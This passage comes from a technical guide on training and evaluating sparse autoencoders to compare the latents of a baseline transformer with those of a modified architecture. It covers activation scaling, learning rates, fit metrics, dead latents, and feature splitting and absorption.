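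The next step is to scale the activations, because their size can differ greatly between the two models. If the baseline's activations are twice as large, its squared errors are four times as large, while an L1 penalty only doubles and a JumpReLU penalty does not change. The same λ is therefore half as strong for the baseline under L1 and a quarter as strong under JumpReLU. The JumpReLU window ε is also in units of the activations, and its usual value of 0.001 is meant for scaled data.

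There are two common ways to scale:

- **One constant for the whole data set.** *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) divides by the average length of the activations. In notes on his website, Sam Stevens recommends an average length of √*d*, so that a given *k* means the same for transformers of different sizes.
- **A separate factor for each token.** Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each vector's entries from every entry, then scale the vector to length 1. This stops the very long vectors at the first positions from dominating the loss, but it also discards any information in a vector's length.

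Stevens's reason does not quite hold for TopK, because multiplying every activation by a constant does not change which *k* latents score highest. The constant affects how far *b* has to move during training, but Gao and colleagues found that SAEs tolerate an extremely wide range in that distance. The constant is still the better choice for an audit because it makes settings transferable between the models, and the auditor can easily undo the scaling before putting a reconstruction back into the model. Subtracting the data set's mean vector is a separate step that mainly affects dead latents.

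### Initialization and decoder norm

Gao and colleagues initialize the decoder with random directions of length 1 and set each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, though the two can diverge during training. They initialize *b* at the geometric median of a sample of activations, a central point that outliers barely affect. The parallel start substantially improved reconstruction and, together with an extra loss term, left few latents dead.

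The SAEs used to measure variation between seeds need independent starting directions. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that one earlier method appeared stable because every run had the same initialization. An auditor who did the same would underestimate how much dictionaries vary and mistake ordinary variation for an effect of architecture.

Some training recipes also keep the decoder directions at length 1. This is essential with an L1 penalty unless the penalty accounts for the directions' lengths. Without either safeguard, the SAE could halve every activation and double every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. The usual method is to rescale the directions after each training step and remove the part of the gradient that would only change their lengths. TopK does not need the constraint, but Gao and colleagues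 found that the constraint slightly improved the fit. It also makes activations easier to compare, because each one equals the length of the vector its latent adds to the reconstruction.

Brzozowski and Chung's method keeps the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at exactly 1. They report better reconstruction, almost no dead latents and more agreement between seeds on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Both models are ordinary transformers, so an auditor who wants to use the method on a modified architecture should first compare it with a standard SAE.

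### Learning rate, tokens and stopping

| Source | Context length | Tokens per batch | Learning rate | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 64 | 131,072 in most runs | Tuned, then constant | Until convergence where possible |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Up to 128 | 4,096 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 billion |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | 1,024 or 2,048 | 2,048 | Warm-up over 1,000 steps, decay after 80% of training | 500 million |
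| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* | 4,096 | 16,384 | 10⁻⁴ after warm-up | 500 million, repeated |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | 1,024 in its probing tests | 4,096 | Constant 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 million |

According to Stevens, nearly everyone trains SAEs with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. The contexts used for training have become longer since 2024, and Gao and colleagues had already suspected that 64 tokens were too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

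Gao and colleagues found that the highest learning rate at which training converges falls as 1/√*m*, where *m* is the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large needs half the rate. They also found that the best rate for training to convergence is about a quarter of the best rate for a limited compute budget. Tuning on short runs may therefore give a rate that is much too high for the full ones.

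Larger dictionaries also need more training tokens. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the number needed for convergence grew with dictionary size $m$ roughly as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so quadrupling the dictionary multiplies the tokens by about 2.3 or 2.5. One set of their runs, with dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents, needed 0.6 to 7.9 billion tokens, depending on dictionary size and learning rate. Google's first Gemma Scope release used 4 billion tokens for its 16,000-latent SAEs and 16 billion for its million-latent ones. The 50 or 500 million tokens common in recent research papers are small by comparison and may not be enough.

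A good fit alone does not show that an SAE was trained on enough data. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs for two layers of Pythia-70M on 200 million activations. These SAEs left about 11% and 16% of the variance unexplained, close to the 12.5% and 14.8% left by public SAEs trained on 8.2 billion tokens. But Li's SAEs used 32 latents per token, compared with 16 in the public ones, and the extra latents could have made up for less training.

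A flat loss curve, the usual sign that training can stop, can be misleading if the learning rate is decaying, because the curve flattens as the steps get smaller, whether or not the SAE has finished learning. A better check is to train one SAE per model for considerably longer and see whether the results change. Brzozowski and Chung did something similar when they repeated their 50-million-token experiments with 500 million tokens.

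*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* chooses checkpoints by the variance explained on held-out activations, and its main experiments keep only SAEs that explain over 85% of the variance. In an audit, such a cut-off could mostly remove SAEs trained on the model that is harder to fit, so the auditor should report how many SAEs from each model failed it.

### Identical settings or equal tuning

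Using identical settings for both models' SAEs rules out a difference in settings as the cause of any difference in latents, but the shared settings may still favor one model. Almost all standard settings come from work on ordinary transformers. If they suit the baseline better, its SAE will fit better, and some of its latents will have no match because the other SAE trained badly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that, with scaled data, their JumpReLU defaults transfer "quite reliably" to other models and layers. However, their published evaluation covers only one model, and the other models they name, the Pythia suite, are also standard transformers.

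In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that the same SAE configuration left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. They could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their main comparison, but a change of architecture could still alter the activations in a way that causes dead latents.

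The alternative is to tune the SAEs for both models with the same budget, candidate settings and selection rule. This gives each SAE a similar chance to fit well. But the chosen settings may differ, so a difference in latents could come from the learning rate rather than the models. Equal tuning also helps only with the settings that are tuned. Simon and colleagues gave every model the same learning-rate sweep, and for many protein and vision models even the best configuration left most latents dead.

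A compromise is to fix the settings that determine what a dictionary can express (the SAE variant, dictionary size, *k*, text and number of tokens) and tune only the learning rate. For each model, the auditor picks the rate with the highest explained variance on held-out text. If either model's best rate is at the edge of the range tested, the auditor should widen the range for both. It is then worth training one more SAE per model at the other model's best rate. If a latent is missing from a model's SAE at one rate but present at the other, the architecture is unlikely to explain its absence.

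The looped-transformer audit covers four models and three layers in each, so trying four learning rates on model seed 1 takes 48 runs. Twelve of these can double as planned SAEs, so the total rises from 60 to 96. That is a substantial increase, but without any tuning, readers could object that differences between the models come from the choice of learning rate.

With JumpReLU or an L1 penalty, "identical settings" is also ambiguous, because the same λ can produce different values of L0 in the two models. An auditor should match L0 rather than λ, since λ has no meaning outside the training procedure.

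### Explained variance and L0

The fraction of variance explained compares the reconstruction with the crudest possible guess, which is to predict the average activation μ for every token:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert x_t-\mu\rVert^2},$$

where *t* runs over the tokens of the evaluation text. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Papers often report the fraction unexplained, 1 − FVE, under the names FVU or normalised error.

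The score depends on how a model distributes its variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction carries 80% of the baseline's variance, and that the modified model has no such direction. If the SAEs reconstruct all of the variance along that direction and half of the rest, the baseline scores 0.9 and the modified model 0.5. A few unusually long vectors can have the same effect, which is one reason to leave out the first token. Errors measured before and after scaling each token separately are not comparable. In an audit, both models' scores should use the original units.

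L0 is the average number of latents with a positive activation on a token. The auditor should compute it on the evaluation text, using the thresholds the SAE uses after training and excluding the same special tokens as for FVE. Reporting the spread also helps, because an average of 50 can come from about 50 active latents on every token, or from 10 on most tokens and several hundred on a few.

### Loss recovered and the raw loss increase

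A reconstruction can have a small squared error and still omit something the model needs. To test for this, the auditor runs the model, replaces the activations at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstructions, and measures how well the model now predicts the next token. Loss recovered expresses the result relative to setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H_{\text{zero}}-H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}}-H_{\text{clean}}}.$$

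$H_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstructions in place of the activations, and $H_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activations removed. This measure is poor for comparing architectures, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

| Invented example | Baseline | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss with the SAE | 3.1 | 3.1 |
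| Loss with the layer removed | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Loss recovered | 4.9 / 5.0 = 98% | 1.9 / 2.0 = 95% |
| Raw loss increase | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both SAEs increase their model's loss by the same amount. The scores differ only because deleting the layer increases the modified model's loss less, which has nothing to do with the quality of its SAE. Architecture could well cause a difference like this. For example, a looped model that feeds the original token vectors back in on each pass may recover from a deletion that would severely degrade an ordinary transformer's predictions.

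A model can also be seriously damaged even when the percentage of loss recovered is high. When Gao and colleagues put reconstructions from their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, into GPT-4, they recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet the resulting loss was that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The percentage is measured against removing the residual stream, which does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

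Auditors should therefore always report the raw loss increase, $H_{\text{SAE}}-H_{\text{clean}}$, preferably with all three losses so that readers can compute either measure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the raw increase as their main measure of fit for JumpReLU. The looped models in the previous section had losses 0.05 to 0.08 nats above their compute-matched baselines, so by this measure even an SAE that adds only 0.1 nats changes the model's predictions more than the architecture did.

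The raw increase is an average, so improvements on some tokens can offset damage on others. Gao and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement and is positive whenever they differ.

None of these measures shows that the latents correspond to features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, yet we would learn nothing about the model from it. Poor fit still limits what an auditor can conclude. If the modified model's SAE leaves 25% of the variance unexplained and the baseline's leaves 12%, a latent found only in the baseline may represent something that the modified model also represents, in the part of its activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct.

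## Dead latents and how they distort the comparison

Latents that never activate add nothing to any reconstruction, so an SAE with 32,768 latents may have a much smaller working dictionary. L0 does not show how many latents are dead. For example, a TopK SAE with *k* = 64 uses 64 latents per token whether it has 30,000 working latents or 5,000. If more latents die in one model's SAE than in the other's, the two dictionaries will differ even if the models represent the same features.

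### Counting them

A latent is dead if it never activates on a large, stated sample of tokens. The number of dead latents depends on the sample size, which varies widely between papers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use 10 million tokens. Simon and colleagues use 100,000 held-out examples. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) counts a latent as dead if it has not activated during the last 10 million tokens of training, so a latent can die and revive several times in one run.

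A latent that fires on one token in a million has about a 90% chance of being counted as dead under Simon and colleagues' definition, but almost no chance under Wang and colleagues'. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data, reports that many of its "dead" latents still fired, but much less often than once per counting window.

Simon and colleagues found that the share of dead latents levels off at about 100,000 examples. A sample of that size may therefore be enough to compare this share between two SAEs, but we can learn little from it about any particular latent. If a latent doesn't activate on *N* independent tokens, we can be 95% confident only that its activation density is below about 3/*N*.

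The count also depends on what qualifies as firing. For JumpReLU and BatchTopK, the auditor should apply the same thresholds as for L0. Some researchers may treat any latent whose firing density is below a small cutoff as dead, which gives a higher count. The auditor should report the counts at several sample sizes, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens.

### Why dead latents stay dead, and what they cost

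Training changes a latent's weights only when the latent is active. Write $w_i$ for its encoder direction and $d_i$ for its decoder direction. For one token, the gradients of the reconstruction loss are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_i}\,\sigma'(p_i)\,(x-b),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial d_i}=2z_i(\hat x-x).$$

If the latent is inactive, its activation $z_i$ and the slope $\sigma'(p_i)$ are zero, so both gradients are zero too. A latent that is inactive on every token can recover only if something else changes, such as the shared vector *b* or the activations of other latents.

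An SAE's effective dictionary size is its number of live latents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two SAEs have 32,768 latents each, and that 2% are dead in the baseline's SAE and 40% in the modified model's. Their effective sizes are about 32,100 and 19,700. If the auditor pairs latents one to one, at least about 39% of the baseline's live latents will have no partner, regardless of what the models represent. The modified model's live latents will also tend to be broader, because a smaller dictionary has less room for feature splitting. An auditor who overlooked the dead latents could report thousands of features as missing from the modified model when its SAE only had too few live latents to match them.

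Dead latents can also create false matches. Their directions stay close to their random starting values, so if both SAEs started from the same random directions, a latent that died in both will look like a nearly perfect match. Auditors should remove dead latents before comparing directions.

### How an offset in the activations kills latents

Simon and colleagues trace much of this death to the activations themselves, and show that it happens before training begins. At that point *b* and *c* are zero and each encoder direction is a random vector of length 1. If μ is the average activation, a latent's pre-activation splits into two parts:

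$$p_i=w_i\cdot x=\underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every token, but the signal varies with the text. In the paper's illustration, one coordinate of the activations is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate has a shift of +10 and fires on every token, while one with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10 and never fires.

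The balance between the two parts depends on

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where σ here stands for the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. The death rate follows from γ in three steps:

1. The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector *v* in *d* dimensions is approximately normal, with standard deviation $\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt d$. The shifts therefore vary across latents with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$, and a typical latent's signal varies across tokens with standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$.
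2. Over *N* tokens, the largest signal is roughly *C* standard deviations, where $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, *C* is 4.26. A latent never has a positive pre-activation if its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$.
3. Dividing this cut-off by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of latents below it:

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

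The width *d* cancels out, so the formula applies equally to models of different widths.

TopK sets a higher bar, because a latent must rank among the *k* largest on at least one token. When γ is large, the signal barely changes the ranking, so nearly the same *k* latents win every time. The bar is then approximately the shift that only *k* of the *m* latents exceed, which is $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/m)$ standard deviations above zero. The same argument now gives

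$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With *k* = 64 and *m* = 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42. At γ = 5, *C*/γ is 0.852, so the formulas give Φ(−0.85) ≈ 20% for latents that are never positive and Φ(1.57) ≈ 94% for latents that start out dead. The 94% includes the 20%, since a latent that is never positive cannot rank in the top *k* for long. Only about 480 latents start out alive.

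| γ | Dead by ReLU before training | Dead by TopK before training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The sample size matters here too. At γ = 5, the ReLU figure would be 27% on 1,000 tokens and 17% on a million.

Simon and colleagues compared these predictions with the starting rates in 454 model-layer combinations from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. These correlations are high for formulas with no fitted constants, though only 87 of the combinations come from language models. The ReLU formula also overestimates the share of dead latents in some layers because real signals can have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signal was typically about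 8 standard deviations, enough to activate many latents predicted to be dead.

### Starting rates are not final rates

These percentages describe an untrained SAE, and training can revive nearly all of its dead latents. In the same study, at one layer of each language model, the share dead by TopK before training ranged from 4% in Pythia-70M to 68% in ModernBERT, with GPT-2 at 33%. Yet the SAEs for the language models in the main comparison could all finish training with no dead latents. A large γ is therefore a warning sign, and the auditor still has to count dead latents after training.

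How many dead latents recover depends on why they were dead. Simon and colleagues studied this with artificial activations, which let them set γ directly. At γ = 20, latents that had been positive but never in the top *k* revived within about 200,000 steps, because the values of the top *k* latents shrank during training and the threshold for joining them fell. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations recovered much more slowly, because their recovery depended on *b* moving towards μ. When the researchers froze *b*, these latents never recovered.

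The vector *b* learns slowly when the offset is large, for two reasons. Gradients for encoder weights grow with the size of the input, but gradients for *b* do not. Live latents also learn to reconstruct the average activation, which removes most of the error that would have moved *b*. At γ of 5 or less, *b* covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had covered about 90% at γ = 20 but only 50–70% at γ of 30 or more, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

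How quickly dead latents recover also depends on the absolute size of the offset. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and their SAEs both started with about 98% of latents dead. After equal training, 98% were still dead in AlphaFold3's SAE, compared with 83% in ESM3's. AlphaFold3's average activation vector was about 160 times as long as ESM3's. Scaling all activations by a single constant may therefore speed up recovery, even though it doesn't change γ.

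A simpler remedy, called mean-centering, is to start *b* at the center of the activations, which removes the shift at once. It reduced the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low. It also improved the dictionary on ESM3, where a centered SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 captured 73.

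### Does a change of architecture alter γ?

That is possible, but the measurements available for gated attention mostly concern token-level outliers rather than dimension-level ones. A *token-level* outlier is a token with extreme activations, often the first token in the window. These massive activations tend to occur on the tokens that serve as attention sinks. A *dimension-level* outlier is a coordinate that takes a large, nearly constant value on almost every token. Dimension-level outliers raise γ, whereas token-level outliers can lower it.

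Suppose a coordinate is 6,000 on one token in 1,024 and zero on the others. Its mean is about 5.9 and its standard deviation about 187, so it adds far more to the denominator of γ than to the numerator. If gated attention removed this spike and changed nothing else, the measured γ would rise. For this reason, Simon and colleagues rescale every token to the same size before computing γ, and auditors should too.

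Gated attention reduces token-level outliers. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, adding a gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The mean largest activation also fell from about 1,053 to 94, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which reviews those experiments. A gate shared by all heads also reduced activations, but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates which respond to the current representation eliminate sinks when applied per head or per channel, but that a static gate suppresses neither sinks nor massive activations.

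Dimension-level outliers seem to be more persistent. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, examined Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention. Its largest residual activation was only 38.5, but one coordinate was still consistently larger than the others across tokens. In 2-billion-parameter models they trained on 120 billion tokens each, the largest activation was about 6,000 with ordinary attention and 2,800 with gated attention. Adding a small gate after each normalisation step lowered it further, to 430, and a similar gate in a larger model reduced the dimension-level outliers. Linear attention lowered the largest activation to 510, but the dimension-level outliers remained.

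This suggests that changes to normalisation may affect γ more than gated attention does, but the evidence is indirect because γ cannot be calculated from a peak activation. A coordinate that swings between large positive and negative values has a high peak but adds to the standard deviation rather than the mean. Simon and colleagues list the differences in γ between architectures as an open question. An auditor can answer it for two models by measuring γ on a batch of activations from each.

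Token-level outliers can still cause dead latents indirectly, by distorting the average used for centering. In one layer of ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead before training when no centering was used. Starting *b* at the ordinary average raised this to 89%, because a few extreme tokens had pulled the average away from the other tokens. Starting it at the geometric median lowered it to 0%. If only the baseline has massive activations, centering both SAEs on the ordinary average could kill latents only in the baseline's SAE.

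### Low-rank activations

Latents can also die when the activations vary mostly along a few directions. A random encoder direction then usually picks up little of the variation, so its latent never ranks in the top *k*. Centering does not help, because it removes the mean of the activations but leaves their spread unchanged.

Wang and colleagues measure this with the effective rank. If the singular values of the centered activations are $s_1,\dots,s_r$ and $q_j=s_j/\sum_l s_l$, then

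$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j\ln q_j\Big).$$

The effective rank equals the number of directions when all of them carry equal weight, and falls towards 1 as a single direction dominates. In the tested models, it was about 60% of the width for attention outputs, but about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the layers with lower effective rank, which included every attention output and the last two MLP outputs, had more dead latents. An audit that compares attention outputs therefore needs more care than one that uses only the residual stream.

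Wang and colleagues leave open whether low rank causes latents to die. Simon and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance, and even after centering, 73% of latents were dead before training. As the researchers gradually evened out the variance, the share of dead latents fell steadily to zero.

The two papers' effective ranks can't be compared directly, because Simon and colleagues square the singular values and Wang and colleagues don't. For singular values of 10 and 1, Wang and colleagues' formula gives 1.36 and the squared version gives 1.06. Centering alone tends not to be enough when the effective rank on the squared scale is below about 2% of the width.

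PCA whitening and Active Subspace Initialization both reduce the number of dead latents. PCA whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance. It removed all dead latents before training in every model that Simon and colleagues tested, but it also makes the SAE give as much weight to directions that originally had low variance as to those that had high variance. Active Subspace Initialization leaves the activations unchanged and initializes the latents in the directions where the activations vary most. When Wang and colleagues combined it with SparseAdam, an optimizer that skips inactive weights, the share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1% in SAEs with a million latents for Llama's attention outputs.

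SparseAdam helps because ordinary Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which become outdated while a latent is inactive. When the latent next fires, the resulting update can be large enough to make it inactive again.

### Comparing the revival methods

| Method | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Periodically gives dead latents new weights aimed at poorly reconstructed inputs | Adds settings of its own and interrupts training |
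| Ghost gradients | Sends dead latents a gradient through a reconstruction made from them | The gradient is tiny when pre-activations are far below zero |
| AuxK | Trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave | Gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations |
| Aligned training | Keeps the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1 | The evidence comes from two ordinary transformers |
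| Mean-centering | Starts *b* at the centre of the activations | Does not prevent death from low rank or from poor training settings |

AuxK is an extra loss that Gao and colleagues introduced. A latent typically counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. AuxK uses the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations to approximate the main reconstruction's error, then adds the squared difference between the error and this approximation to the loss with a weight of 1/32. This takes about 10% more compute. At moderate γ, AuxK helps by keeping latents from turning permanently negative as the threshold for the top *k* falls. It helps much less at high γ because it does not make *b* learn faster. On ESM3, AuxK left about 25% of latents dead, while centering left almost none.

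A low count of dead latents after AuxK can also be misleading. In the largest dictionaries Wang and colleagues trained, AuxK left fewer dead latents than Active Subspace Initialization alone, but reconstruction was worse. The revived latents contributed little, so the effective dictionary size overstated what the SAE could do.

Aligned training prevents latents from dying instead of reviving them. For a decoder direction *u* and a vector *a* of trainable numbers, Brzozowski and Chung define the encoder direction as

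$$w=a+\frac{1-a\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u,$$

which makes *w*·*u* equal to 1. For example, if *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *a* = (1, 0), then *w* = (1.24, 0.32), and *w*·*u* = 0.744 + 0.256 = 1. In their experiments, about 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, and almost none with aligned training. The constraint does not stop *w* from pointing away from the average activation, however, so there is no obvious reason for it to solve the offset problem at high γ.

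Starting *b* at the geometric median is a sensible default for an audit because it takes little compute and removes a known cause of dead latents. An auditor who adds AuxK should add it for both models.

### When one model's SAE has many more dead latents

The auditor can look for the cause in the following order, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Recount the dead latents on the same tokens at several sample sizes. If the gap closes as the sample grows, the latents are rare and not dead. The gap should also be larger than the gap between SAEs that differ only in seed.
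2. Count the dead latents before training, separating those that are never positive from those that are positive but never selected. If the SAEs started from comparable random weights, a clear gap at this point comes from the activations.
3. Measure γ for both models. If it is high for either, start *b* at the geometric median in both SAEs and retrain them.
4. If many latents are still dead before training, measure the effective rank. PCA whitening suits the extreme cases, and Active Subspace Initialization suits milder ones such as attention outputs.
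5. If the latents die only during training, check the learning rate, the optimizer and the sparsity. In one centered ReLU SAE that started with no dead latents, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of them. *SynthSAEBench* found more dead BatchTopK latents at an L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss. The auditor should also recheck L0 after any fix, because some JumpReLU SAEs in Simon and colleagues' study avoided dead latents only by using more than 640 per token when the target was 64.
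6. If the gap remains, consider whether the modified model has fewer features to find. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a dictionary with more latents than the layer has concepts will contain dead latents or duplicates. To test this, the auditor can enlarge the modified model's dictionary until its effective size matches the baseline's. If the number of live latents stops growing and the fit stops improving, the explanation becomes more plausible. The count still cannot show how many features the model has, because some of the live latents may be duplicates.

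## How dictionary size and sparsity change what is found

Even when no latents die, the features an SAE finds depend on the dictionary size and L0, which the auditor chooses. An auditor who compares two models at only one setting may mistake an effect of these choices for a difference between the models.

### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post by Bussmann and Leask, gives an example from GPT-2 small. A dictionary of 768 latents had one latent for weekdays, while a dictionary of 49,152 had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The direction of the weekday latent was close to the average of the directions for single days.

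This feature splitting lowers the training loss because a broad latent has only one direction, which can only approximate the variants it covers. Suppose a feature is present on 1,000 tokens, and its contribution to the activation is (1, 0.4) on 600 of them and (1, −0.6) on the other 400. The best single direction is (1, 0), which leaves an average squared error of

$$0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24.$$

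With one latent for each of the two variants, the SAE has no error and only one of these latents fires on each token. It could also reach zero error by keeping the broad latent and adding others for the deviations from it, but then two latents would fire on every token. The pressure for sparsity therefore favours splitting the broad latent.

### Feature absorption

Splitting is often harmless because the narrow latents are still easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks sensible, even though it fails to fire in some cases where a more specific latent has absorbed its direction.

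*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the word "short". Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction *s* and the word "short" by a direction *h*. The activation on "short" then contains *s* + *h*, and a dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct it. If the "short" latent instead learns the direction *s* + *h* and the "starts with S" latent stays inactive on this word, the reconstruction is just as good with only one latent active.

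Every common way of enforcing sparsity favors using one latent for *s* + *h* over using two separate latents. If *s* and *h* are perpendicular and have length 1, a JumpReLU penalty falls from 2λ to λ. An L1 penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ, because a decoder direction of length 1 along *s* + *h* needs an activation of √2. A TopK SAE can use the freed latent for something else.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption with four perpendicular artificial features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences. The rarer feature's latent learned the sum of the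 two directions.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters, then gave a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise each letter from the residual stream at the new word, holding out 20% of the data for testing. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

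No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. At low L0, the latents tended to have high precision (most of their firings were correct) but low recall (they missed many words with the right letter). At high L0, the pattern reversed.

In one layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59, the main latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

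The researchers then set latents to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", zeroing the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. When they took the probe's direction out of this latent beforehand, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model used the absorbed direction to spell the word.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if another latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigned to the letter. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

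Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including those trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. It also does not work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt.

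If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on some S words in the modified model's SAE but fires on all of them in the baseline's, this may be because the modified model's SAE has a larger dictionary or a lower L0. Training the same probe on both models is a better test of whether they represent first letters equally well.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would converge on the right set of latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

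The first method, stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. The experiments used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably had that information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

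Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by direction. They call a latent *novel* if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise. Bussmann and Leask report what happened when they added each latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one:

| Highest similarity to a latent in the smaller SAE | Latents | Error fell | Error rose |
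|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error when added to it, and adding all 657 reduced it by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. One of them fires on "make sure", and the most similar latent in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The 0.7 cut-off is less reliable for identifying reconstruction latents, because about a third of them also reduced the error. Bussmann and Leask call the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary", and the later paper used 0.4 for Gemma Scope SAEs.

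Leask and colleagues replaced latents in the smaller SAE with similar reconstruction latents from the larger one, to avoid counting the same information twice. These swaps reduced L0 on average, because the larger SAE represented the same information with fewer active latents. They could move gradually from the 768-latent dictionary to one with 12,288 by first adding the novel latents and then making the swaps.

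### Dictionaries of decoder directions

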